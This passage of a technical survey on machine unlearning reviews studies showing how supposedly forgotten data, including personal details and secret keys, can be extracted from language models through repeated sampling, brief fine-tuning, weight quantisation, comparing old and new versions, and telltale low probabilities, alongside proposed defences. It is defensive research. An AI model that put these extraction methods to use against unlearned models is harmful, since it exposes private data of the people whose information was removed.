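Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the effect of repeated attempts without changing the question. They sampled 200 answers to each forgotten TOFU question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ answers would leak. If $c$ of the $n$ sampled answers leak, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

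With two leaks among 200 answers, this gives about 10% for ten attempts and 87% for 128.

Sampling works because the first few tokens often determine the rest of the answer. After unlearning, the most likely opening is usually a refusal or a wrong answer, but sampling occasionally picks the first token of the true answer instead. Reisizadeh and colleagues show an example in which the model becomes much more confident about the remaining tokens after that first token.

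The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one leaking answer, again for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. A separate model checked whether each answer implied the true one. BLUR-NPO is a later variant of NPO, and Reisizadeh and colleagues designed RULE to resist this attack.

| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| Retrained reference | 16.9 | 62.2 |
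| GradDiff | 26.1 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 55.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from the steep rise that existing methods achieve only limited forgetting, but this looks too strong given the retrained reference's results. The reference was not trained on the fictional authors, yet with 128 samples it was counted as leaking the answers to 62.2% of the questions, through lucky guesses and perhaps some scoring errors. The original model exceeded the reference by 26.4 points and NPO exceeded it by 12.3, so NPO had removed slightly more than half of the difference, compared with about 69% when measured with one sample. Repeated sampling therefore reveals knowledge that NPO left behind, but much less than NPO's raw leakage rate of 74.5% suggests. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the reference.

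Two of the paper's examples show the difference between a guess and a leak. One question, from a benchmark of BBC news articles called MUSE-News, asks for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666. The NPO model produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples, but so did the reference model, which was retrained without the article. A TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date. The NPO model's most revealing answer out of 128 was the correct name, Moshe Ben-David, while the reference's was a wrong one, Amos Golan. The second case is much better evidence that the NPO model retained a trace of the data it was meant to forget.

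A developer who hosts the model can limit this route by controlling how it samples. On TOFU, leakage hardly increased with more samples when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A top-p of 0.2 usually leaves only the most likely token, so sampling behaves almost like greedy decoding. An adversary who has the weights, or who can set top-p through the interface, can remove the limit.

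### Brief further training

Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the unlearned model and ask again. Customers of a hosted model may be able to do the same if its developer offers fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can recover forgotten answers even when its training examples don't contain them.

Suppose the original model, asked for a person's email address, gives the correct address a logit of 8, a wrong address 3 and a refusal 5. (Real addresses have several tokens, but this example treats each as one.) Unlearning raises only the refusal's logit, to 10. The model now usually refuses, but the correct address's logit is still five higher than the wrong one's. If training on a few other examples then teaches the model to answer such questions again, the refusal's logit falls back and the correct address is about 148 times as likely as the wrong one. A model that had never learned the address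 would give both about the same logit, so the same training would only make it guess.

The retrained reference is therefore the right control for testing whether fine-tuning teaches the answers anew. If it recovers as much as the unlearned model after fine-tuning on the same examples, the examples supplied the information. If it recovers much less, the unlearned model must have kept some of that information.

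In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this control for 19 unlearning methods. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles and on personal details from the emails of Enron, an American energy company whose correspondence a regulator made public. For the retrained reference, they used only the news articles. After unlearning 20% of the personal details, they asked the model for each one directly, then with a few worked examples in the prompt, and finally after fine-tuning the model on 50 examples. They counted an answer only if it contained the exact detail.

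The table shows the percentage of details recovered. This percentage is based on the unlearned 20% for the unlearned models and on the whole set for the original and reference models. The last column scores answers to questions about retained news.

| Model | Direct question | Examples in prompt | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning epochs | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.53 | 29.94 | 60.60 | 3 | 27.35 |
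| Retrained reference | 0.02 | 4.95 | 13.14 | 3 | 26.69 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49 | 0.49 | 54.27 | 10 | 26.71 |
| NPO | 0.49 | 0.24 | 56.83 | 3 | 23.78 |
| DPO | 0.00 | 30.61 | 65.98 | 10 | 9.97 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 18.32 | 10 | 8.35 |

NPO gives the clearest comparison because its fine-tuning lasted as long as the reference's. On direct questions, it looks almost as good as retraining. After fine-tuning, the NPO model reproduced 56.83% of the details, close to the original model's 60.60% and far above the reference's 13.14%. By that measure, unlearning removed only about 8% of the difference between the original and the reference. The result for gradient ascent is similar but a little less certain, since its fine-tuning took ten epochs and the reference's took only three.

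The 50 training examples are too few to account for this recovery directly. The published percentages imply that the unlearned set contained about 820 details, so even if all 50 examples came from that set, they would make up only 6% of it. The examples seem mostly to have taught the models to answer this kind of question, which would also explain why the original model's rate rose from 14.53% to 60.60%. The reference's 13.14% probably includes guesses based on the usual format of a company email address. Some of it could also be real memory, because the Enron emails were public long before the release of the pretrained model that all these versions share.

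The model unlearned with DPO never revealed a detail when asked directly, but with a few examples in the prompt it revealed details at a rate of 30.61%, slightly above the original model's rate. Prompting alone, without fine-tuning, could bypass the refusal that DPO had trained.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 424 TOFU questions about authors' birthplaces and dates of birth. Gradient ascent reduced direct recovery to zero, but fine-tuning brought back 26.19% of the unlearned answers, compared with 2.13% for the retrained reference. Only 8.82% of the biographical details outside the unlearning run came back, although one would expect details not directly unlearned to return at least as easily. Overlap between the fine-tuning examples and the unlearned questions could explain this, but the reference's low rate suggests that brief fine-tuning taught few answers outright.

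### Why the change is shallow

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the true answer, so the email example, where training makes a refusal more likely, fits them less well than it fits DPO. Models trained with these methods still appear to learn something general. After gradient ascent on 20% of the Enron details, direct recovery of the other 80% fell to 0.43%, almost the same rate as for the targeted details. Fine-tuning then brought recovery of both groups back to around 54%. One would expect this if the model had learned to stop giving out details of this type but had kept most of them.

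Chen and colleagues call the spread to other details a ripple effect and relate it to the model's gradients. Gradient ascent suppressed a non-target detail more strongly the more its gradient resembled the average gradient of the targets (a correlation of 0.73). Its owner's position in the network of Enron correspondents made no difference. The two explanations are consistent, since the same weight change lowers the probability of examples with similar gradients.

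Hidden states also suggest that the change happens late in the network. Chen and colleagues compared the original and unlearned models layer by layer with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of hidden states have the same structure. For NPO, the score stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28 and then dropped sharply. A particular email address could still be missing from those states, because losing a few details would have little effect on the score. But together with the recovery after fine-tuning, the high scores are good evidence that most of the original computation was still in place.

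RMU changed the earlier layers more, with a score of 0.83 at layer 20, and resisted fine-tuning much better. It also reduced the news score from 27.35 to 8.35, so part of its resistance may come from general damage to the model.

A variant called benign relearning uses harmless text only loosely related to the forgotten material. Rybak and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues' *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) as finding that this can also reverse unlearning. This would matter for open code models because people routinely fine-tune them on their own repositories, and some users might accidentally restore forgotten code.

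### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. It can undo unlearning if the unlearning changed the weights only slightly. Suppose the lower-precision format can store only multiples of 0.01. A weight of 0.0312 in the original model and 0.0335 after unlearning rounds to 0.03 in both cases, which erases the change.

If unlearning moves weights by 1% of the gap between storable values, about 99% of the weights round to the same value as before. The remaining 1% jump a whole step, so some of the effect survives, but as a few large, scattered changes instead of many small, coordinated ones. Coarser formats make this worse. A 4-bit format has 16 possible values and an 8-bit format has 256, so over the same range the 4-bit gaps are about 17 times as wide.

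Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, which found that quantising an unlearned model, which means rounding its weights, can restore forgotten knowledge. This recovery is unusually clear evidence that a trace remained, because rounding uses no training examples or hints and so cannot teach the model the answer. Testers would still need to quantise the retrained reference model to see how often it guesses correctly.

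Developers often keep unlearning updates small to preserve the model's utility, but the smaller the update, the more of it rounding removes when the model is compressed. An ordinary user who downloads a compressed version of an open model could therefore get one with the forgotten behaviour restored.

### Altered images in classifiers

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, looked for remaining traces of forgotten images in image classifiers, which label pictures and generate nothing. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they made a classifier unlearn half of the training images in one class. They then altered the forgotten images too slightly for a person to notice and compared the unlearned classifier with a retrained one.

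For a forgotten image with label $y$, let $x'$ be a randomly altered copy within a small distance of it. Hsu and colleagues define residual knowledge as

$$r = \frac{\Pr[\text{unlearned model labels } x' \text{ as } y]}{\Pr[\text{retrained model labels } x' \text{ as } y]}$$

A ratio above 1 means the unlearned classifier recognises altered copies more often than the retrained one does. With alterations of size 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge.

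The comparison matters because a classifier can label a forgotten image correctly without having trained on it. The retrained classifier labelled about 90% of the forgotten images correctly because it had learned the class from the other half of the images.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that, for inputs with many dimensions, unlearned and retrained models have some chance of disagreeing near an image, even when the unlearning method comes with a statistical guarantee of similarity. The guarantee has two parameters, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, and smaller values mean that the two models are harder to tell apart. The probability of disagreement is at least roughly $2\delta/(1-e^{-\epsilon})$, or about 3 in 100,000 when $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The proof assumes that the inputs lie on a sphere and that the two models agree on at most half of it, but real photographs occupy only a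 tiny part of such a sphere.

The tester in this experiment must already have an image to alter, so no image is recovered and the result is closer to membership inference than to extraction. A similar test for code could rename the variables in the prefix of a forgotten snippet and compare how often the unlearned model and the retrained reference continue the snippet.

### Training against recovery

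Some unlearning methods include the recovery attack in their training. RULE begins with an ordinary unlearning run. In every later epoch, it samples several answers to each forgotten question, adds any that leak to the forget set, and trains on the enlarged set. On TOFU, this reduced leakage with 128 samples to 4.1%, and the model's score on retained questions (0.397) was slightly higher than that of the retrained reference model (0.382).

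This is a strong result against the attack RULE trained on, with the same kind of sampling. It is also far below the reference's 62.2%, so the model avoids true answers that an ignorant model would often guess. RULE was less effective on MUSE-News, where the forgotten material is whole articles and the training questions had to come from a separate step. With 16 samples, its leakage score was 0.50, compared with 0.77 for NPO and 0.54 for BLUR-NPO.

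Chen and colleagues designed their method, representation anchoring unlearning (RAU), to change more than the last few layers. It trains the hidden states from a chosen layer onwards to match those of the base model, which had not yet trained on the private details. When RAU started at layer 20, fine-tuning recovered 34.14% of the unlearned details, compared with 47.80% for layer 16 and 49.14% for layer 24. Even the lowest of these rates is more than twice the reference's. The news score stayed at 27.70, so RAU avoided the damage that RMU caused.

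RAU also needs a base model from before the private data entered training. A developer has one if the data arrived in a late fine-tuning stage. If a code model memorised a file during pretraining, the only earlier model is untrained or partly trained, and its hidden states would make a poor target.

For classifiers, Hsu and colleagues propose RURK, which trains the model to misclassify slightly altered versions of the forgotten images while keeping its accuracy on retained ones. On CIFAR-10, RURK's average gap from a classifier retrained without the forgotten images was 2.65 percentage points across four accuracy measures. This was the smallest gap of the methods they tested, but a simpler method was close behind at 2.71. RURK's classifier could not relearn the forgotten images within 30 epochs of fine-tuning, while the retrained classifier needed about 17, so RURK makes these images harder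 to learn than they would be for a model that had never seen them.

Chen and colleagues mention another approach, sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights that still work after a small shift in any direction. In principle this should help against both fine-tuning and rounding, because both shift the weights, but fine-tuning can shift them further than the training allowed for.

Each of these methods needs testing against attacks not used in its training. A model that doesn't reveal the answer in 128 samples of the usual question might still reveal it when the question is reworded or after fine-tuning on 50 examples. REBEL's results show that one test can be a poor predictor of another. Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO had forgotten about equally well when measured by overlap with the true answer, but REBEL recovered 36.25% of the answers from one and 60% from the other.

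### Facts and snippets

Most of these experiments recover facts, which can be worded in many ways, so "She was born in Tel Aviv" and "her birthplace is Tel Aviv" both count. A code snippet has to be reproduced nearly token for token. If unlearning leaves each correct token with a probability of 90%, sampling gives a three-token answer about 73% of the time and an exact 50-token span only 0.5% of the time. The information left after unlearning may therefore be enough to recover a birthplace but far too little to recover a file.

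Long snippets give an adversary an extra advantage, because each correct token provides context for the next. This advantage is greatest against methods that train the model towards a template. PROD acts on every position, so an adversary who recovers the first token will find the second just as hard to recover, at least if PROD has trained for long enough.

The results for reworded questions probably apply least to code. People can ask about a birthplace in hundreds of ways, and a model may have learned many related facts, but a random access key can't be paraphrased or inferred from anything else the model learned. A prompt for code can still include related context, such as a test file that calls the forgotten function or documentation that describes it. But if the model then writes the same algorithm in different code, the prompt has recovered only the idea of the snippet, not its text.

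PrivUn comes closest to the case of leaked secrets, because it requires an exact string and most of its forgotten details are useless if one character is wrong. Its results are therefore a serious warning for anyone who unlearns keys and then publishes the weights. Two differences could change the outcome. Email addresses follow patterns that help a model guess them, whereas most of a key is random, so losing less information would make a key unrecoverable. Chen and colleagues also planted the details through fine-tuning, as the code experiments did with their snippets.

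Verbatim recovery is easier to judge because a program can compare strings exactly, so a search over thousands of prompts would not accumulate a judge's errors as REBEL's might. Guessing is also less of a problem with random keys. A retrained reference model may produce an author's birthplace by chance in 128 attempts but will practically never produce a key, so a single exact recovery of a key is convincing by itself.

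The largest gap in the evidence for code is a test that fine-tunes an unlearned model and then checks for exact matches. Fine-tuning in CodeUnlearn-Bench recovered only interface patterns, which behave more like facts than like snippets. A direct test would be to fine-tune a thoroughly trained PROD model and a retrained reference for the same time on the same 50 unrelated snippets, then count the long exact spans each produces from the forget set. Quantising both models and counting again would take almost no extra work.

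## What "not exposing the forgotten data" can mean

In the abstracts of both versions of their paper, Jiang and colleagues write that PROD resists adversarial attacks "without generating or exposing the data to be forgotten". "Generating" clearly refers to the model's output. "Exposing" is vaguer and has at least three plausible readings:

- The unlearned model's outputs do not show the forgotten code.
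- The unlearning objective does not use the forgotten code.
- The final weights come from training that never included the forgotten code.

PROD can meet at most the first, since it starts from weights that memorised the snippet and needs the snippet throughout training. That may be enough for a company that wants a hosted model to stop reproducing a proprietary file. Someone whose password leaked may not want to give that password to the developer. What the weights still contain matters most if the developer publishes them.

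### Why a supplied prefix should lead elsewhere

The argument for PROD's resistance to prefix injection is that a model must output the right token at every step to continue a snippet word for word, and PROD trains it to output a different token at each step. A model given a true prefix should therefore soon leave the snippet, and its first wrong token changes the context for everything after it.

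Because token probabilities multiply, an exact continuation quickly becomes less likely as it gets longer. The table assumes that every correct token has the same probability.

| Probability of each correct token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | negligible |

These figures are for one sampled output. At 90% per token, the 0.5% chance of producing the whole 50-token span is still too high for safety, because an adversary who drew about 580 samples would have a 95% chance of getting it at least once. Greedy decoding would output the span every time.

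PROD aims to push token probabilities much lower than 90%, but it does not have to succeed at every position. Suppose 49 of the 50 tokens stay at 99% and PROD cuts one to 1%. Each sample then has a 0.6% chance of reproducing the span, so about 490 samples would probably be enough to recover it. With three tokens at 1%, the adversary would need almost five million. Long snippets are therefore well protected against sampling if PROD suppresses at least a handful of tokens in every stretch, but a single suppressed token gives little protection.

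### Where the argument is weaker

The premise about different tokens is only reliable in contexts that PROD trained on. Jiang and colleagues limited training sequences to 1,024 tokens. If their code cut longer files off there, PROD never trained on the rest. If it split them, the later pieces appeared without the code that precedes them in the file. In either case, a long enough prompt puts the model in a context that training did not cover. A prompt from a fork of the file with a new header or translated comments would also do this.

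The unlearned model could also deviate from the snippet and then resume it, because the original model may have been able to predict the rest of a function even after one variable name changed. If the unlearned model changed one token in every 60, it would still output exact spans of 59 tokens. It is not known how often a thoroughly trained PROD model does this.

Lowering each token's probability protects a secret less than a longer piece of code, because the secret has fewer tokens. An example email address in Chen and colleagues' PrivUn paper splits into only five tokens. If unlearning cut the probability of each token to 10%, one sample would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the address. But a model that can still write addresses will probably supply the @ sign and the end of the domain. With only three uncertain tokens, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, and about 3,000 samples would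 give the adversary a 95% chance of getting the address at least once. Jiang and colleagues did not test PROD on secrets, so there is no measurement of how far it lowers the probabilities of a key's tokens.

PrivUn's forgetting score would suit such a test. It is the drop in the log-probability of the exact string between the original and the unlearned model. How to interpret the score depends on the length of the string. If each token of a five-token address falls from 99% to 50%, the score is 3.4 and the model still produces the address in 3% of samples. The same score on a 50-token span would mean that each token still had a probability of about 92%.

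The argument also covers only verbatim copying. After `total_`, the most likely token other than `price` may well be `cost`, so PROD could train a model to write the same function with different names. PROD's BLEU score of 0.05 under prefix injection makes light renaming unlikely for most files. BLEU usually combines the overlap of runs of one to four tokens, so if one token in ten differed at random, the score would be around 0.77. But a line-by-line rewrite of the same algorithm could still score very low. Detecting one would require comparing the programs' behavior or structure, and Jiang and colleagues compared only text.

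Finally, the argument concerns outputs, not what the weights still hold. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how much can be inferred about the weights from good outputs. They trained a small language model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and an ideal reference, the "oracle", on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions matched the oracle's almost perfectly on both languages. When they trained both models on Korean again, for up to 500 steps, the matched model learned it much faster than the oracle. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, where the skills to be removed were multiplication and division.

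No practical unlearning method matches the ideal outputs as closely as this one did, yet relearning from the old weights was still easy. PROD aims at a cruder target than an oracle's predictions, so there is little reason to expect its weights to retain less of the forgotten data. This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues did not test PROD or code, and the whole language their model had to forget is much broader than a file.

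### Unlearning without being given the answer

Partial Model Collapse (PMC) needs no copy of the forgotten answer. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, designed it mainly for question answering. They object that existing methods put the private text back into the training data, which they say risks reinforcing the exposure and contradicts the principle of using private data as little as possible.

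Model collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, draws two samples and refits itself to them. Half the time both samples are the same, and the model never gives the other answer again. After ten rounds, the chance that the model still gives both answers is 1 in 1,024. PMC steers this process so that the memorised answer disappears.

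At each step, PMC samples several answers to a question from the current model, scores them and trains the model on the answer with the highest score. A separate term trains on retained questions to preserve utility. The score for a sampled answer $x$ is

$$r(x) = 1 - \text{ROUGE-L}(x, y)$$

where $y$ is the answer the original model gave under greedy decoding. ROUGE-L measures how much of $y$ appears in $x$ in the same order, so the score favours samples that are least like the original answer.

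A simplified calculation shows how fast this can work. Suppose the memorised answer has probability $q$ and every other answer scores higher. PMC trains on the memorised answer only if all $n$ samples are that answer, which happens with probability $q^n$. If the model fits the selected answers perfectly, $q$ becomes $q^n$ in the next round. With $q = 0.9$ and $n = 5$, the probability of the memorised answer falls to 59% after one round, 7% after two, and about two in a million after three.

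PMC should have more trouble with strongly memorised answers. If $q$ is 0.9999, five samples include a different answer only about once in 2,000 rounds, and in the rest PMC trains the model on the answer it is supposed to forget. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that PMC cannot work if the model gives only one answer, but report not encountering this in practice. In one ablation, though, Phi-1.5, the smallest of their three models, needed at least ten samples per question to reach the maximum score. An extractable key is usually strongly memorised, so this could be an obstacle to using PMC on code.

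### How far PMC avoids the private data

PMC uses something very close to the forgotten answer, even though nobody has to supply that answer. Before unlearning, the three models' greedy answers had ROUGE-L scores of 0.92 to 0.99 against the true answers in the forget set. The reference answer $y$ is therefore nearly a copy of the private data, and PMC compares samples with it throughout training. Scholten and colleagues also accept that early samples may contain sensitive information. They argue that this phase is short, while gradient ascent keeps using the same text until the end, which seems a fair point.

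For a leaked key, PMC could still have a practical advantage over PROD. The owner could tell the developer which file and line to look at, and the developer could prompt the model with the code before the key without ever receiving the key itself. (The developer would see it in the model's early samples if the model had memorised it.)

The advantage mostly disappears for a long file. In a small experiment on news text, Scholten and colleagues cut each sentence at eight random positions and had the model complete it from the words before the cut. They describe the experiment as a pilot and draw no conclusions from it. Applying the same approach to a source file would mean prompting the model with the file's own text, so the developer would need most of the code the method is meant to avoid using.

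PMC resisted extraction very well in its developers' tests. They used it to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget 400 TOFU questions, then sampled 100 answers to each question and kept the one closest to the true answer. For nearly every question, even that answer had no similarity to the true one. The result held when they forced each reply to start with a neutral phrase that introduces an answer. A model trained to say "I don't know" also resisted plain sampling, but it leaked heavily once it was prevented from starting with that refusal.

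This is stronger evidence of resistance to repeated sampling than PROD has, but it has limits. Each method was run only once. The forced opening was a generic phrase, so the test did not check what happens when an adversary supplies the first words of the true answer. Llama models under PMC also typically gave empty answers to the forgotten questions, because an empty answer receives the maximum score. An empty completion is harmless after a password variable but much less acceptable halfway through a function. Scholten and colleagues left recovery by further training to future work, and they did not test code.

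### Weights that never learned the code

The obvious way to get weights that never learned the forgotten code is to retrain the model without it. This requires a full training run, and the developer must first find every copy of the code in the training data, which may be difficult if many people have forked the repository.

Distillation is a possible alternative, in which a new model (the student) is trained to reproduce the predictions of an existing one (the teacher). In the Korean experiment, Lee and colleagues also distilled the oracle into a randomly initialised student. This student's predictions matched the oracle's about as well as the fine-tuned bilingual model's did, but it learned Korean almost as slowly as the oracle. The bilingual model's fast relearning must therefore have come from its old weights.

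Developers do not have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues repeated the distillation with teachers unlearned by gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, or MaxEnt, which trains the model towards uniform predictions on the forget set. Every student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and some relearned nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student's robustness depended on the teacher. In arithmetic, the RMU student was less robust than the MaxEnt student, and its teacher had 62% accuracy on the retained problems and 6.8% on the forgotten ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

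Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs). It starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind normally used to initialise a model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the damage. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs the student until it reaches at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or has gone through the training data once. More damage makes the student more robust but lengthens the repair.

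At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires labeling every document. In a more realistic test on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered the average score on a general-knowledge test by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues think the score fell because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

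Distillation still takes 60–80% as much compute as retraining, which is a lot for removing one leaked key. It makes more sense for developers who already distill large models into smaller ones, because they can unlearn first and get the added robustness for little extra compute.

A distilled student does not quite meet the condition that training never included the forgotten code. Lee and colleagues distilled on unlabelled data that still contained the forgotten material, so the student received that material as input but learned the teacher's suppressed predictions for it. A student trained this way on code would copy whatever the teacher still leaks. If a PROD teacher gives a correct token a probability of 40% in some context, the student will learn to do the same. UNDO also keeps part of the old weights unless $\alpha$ is 1.

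Distillation would probably work well for random keys, although this is untested. The student cannot work out a key from other code, so if the teacher's predictions never favour the key, the student has no obvious way to learn it. Testing this would need a different attack from the one Lee and colleagues used. They fine-tuned each model on the forgotten material, which makes sense for a language, but fine-tuning on a secret key would teach the model the key.

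### Suppression that marks what is missing

Unlearning can itself reveal information if it makes the forgotten text unnaturally unlikely. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, and reworded the correct answers so that they did not match the forgotten text exactly. When an NPO model gave one option a very low probability, that option was often the correct answer. An adversary who could see the probabilities might therefore find the forgotten answer by choosing the least likely option. PMC's model showed no such pattern.

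The NPO model was also less likely to predict words from the forget set in unrelated text. In Wikipedia passages, it gave these words a probability that was on average 12 percentage points lower than a model trained only on the retain set did. For some words, the probability fell from near certainty to almost zero.

Something similar could happen with PROD, whose target gives zero probability even to the opening bracket after `range`. If an unlearned model avoids the bracket in one particular context, that is a strong sign that the context is in the forget set. The adversary could notice this without the retrained reference, because any ordinary code model gives that bracket a probability close to 1.

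The tokens that the model avoids could reveal part of a key. Take a hexadecimal key in which every character is one token, and suppose that the original model spread the small probability not given to the true character evenly over the 15 wrong ones. PROD's tail cut would keep 12 of the wrong characters and set the targets for the other three and the true character to zero. If training reached this target, the true character would be one of four that the model avoids, leaving two unknown bits per character instead of four. A 40-character key would still have 80 unknown bits, far too many to guess, but an eight-character key would have only 65,536 possibilities. This calculation is idealised, and real tokenisers often put several characters in one token, but it is a reason to test PROD on short secrets with the token probabilities visible.

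Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, asked the broader question of whether someone can tell that a model has been through unlearning at all. They used RMU and NPO to remove hazardous knowledge from four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They then trained simple classifiers to distinguish each unlearned model from its original, using either the text of the model's answers or its final internal activations.

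NPO was easy to detect. For Zephyr-7B, the smallest model, the classifier was right 99–100% of the time from text alone, even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material. RMU was harder to detect from text. On general-knowledge questions, the classifier's accuracy was 54% for Zephyr-7B, close to guessing, but 96% for the 34-billion-parameter model. With activations, the classifier was more than 98% accurate for all four models when it was trained and tested on the same model.

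Much of NPO's trace came from worse answers on all kinds of prompts, so a method that preserves utility better, as PROD seems to, may leave a weaker trace in text. The main comparison was between unlearned models and their originals, and any further training might produce some of the same difference. Many developers would announce that they had used unlearning, so detecting it reveals little.

In a second test, which is more worrying for privacy, Chen, Pal and colleagues checked whether an unlearned model's predictions show which prompts concern the forgotten material. Using four simple measures, such as how concentrated the predictions were, they correctly classified more than 70% of prompts in a set where half concerned that material. An adversary who doesn't know what the developer removed could use such a signal to narrow the search. But the forgotten material in this test was two broad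 subject areas, and finding one snippet among millions of files would require far fewer false alarms.

### Comparing the old and new versions

Even perfect retraining offers limited protection if the adversary kept the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained model on a full dataset to get the old version, and fine-tuned the same pretrained model on everything except the forget set to get the new one. Their adversary knows the start of each forgotten passage and has either the weights of both versions or saved token probabilities from both.

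Comparing the two versions helps because they differ most in predictions that depended on the forgotten data. Suppose the old model gives the true next token a probability of 30% and a more common token 40%, while the new model gives them 2% and 55%. Either model alone would output the common token. The fall from 30% to 2% points to the true token, and the attack gives extra weight to such differences.

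The table shows the percentage of forgotten passages for which the output contained every word of the true continuation in the right order. Each forget set was 10% of the dataset.

| Model and data | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, news articles | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, news articles | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Phi-1.5, fictional authors | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
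| Llama 2 7B, fictional authors | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Phi-1.5, biology papers | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, biology papers | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The new version alone leaks almost nothing, but releasing it increases the total leak because it helps the adversary extract more from the old version. On a set of synthetic medical records, the leak rate rose from 14% with the old version alone to 21% with both.

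These results overstate the added risk somewhat. Wu and colleagues gave the adversary only one greedy output from the old model, and repeated sampling might have recovered some of the same passages without the new model. For Llama 2 on news articles, the old model alone produced most of what comparing the two models recovered. The gain also shrank when the old model had trained on the forget set for more epochs and memorised it more strongly.

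As a defence, Wu and colleagues added unrelated text to the new version's training data, so that the two models would differ for other reasons too. Extraction declined only slightly, even with ten times as much unrelated text as forgotten text. A second defence, adding random noise to the training updates, worked better, but enough noise to remove most of the adversary's gain left the model hardly more useful on the retained data than before fine-tuning.

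Wu and colleagues did not test code, but comparing the old and new models may be even more informative when the new one was unlearned with PROD. Two separately trained models differ in many small ways unrelated to the forget set. PROD edits the old model directly and lowers the probability of the forgotten tokens from near one to near zero, so the largest differences should be on the forgotten code. An adversary could run both models on a large collection of public files and look for files on which their predictions differ sharply. This might reveal which file a company had asked the developer to remove, and the adversary could then use the old model to reproduce the parts they lack.

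Developers cannot take back weights after releasing them, but a developer who hosts the model can retire the old version when the new one goes live and stop returning token probabilities. That would block this comparison unless the adversary had already saved the old model's probabilities and could estimate the new model's by sampling many outputs.
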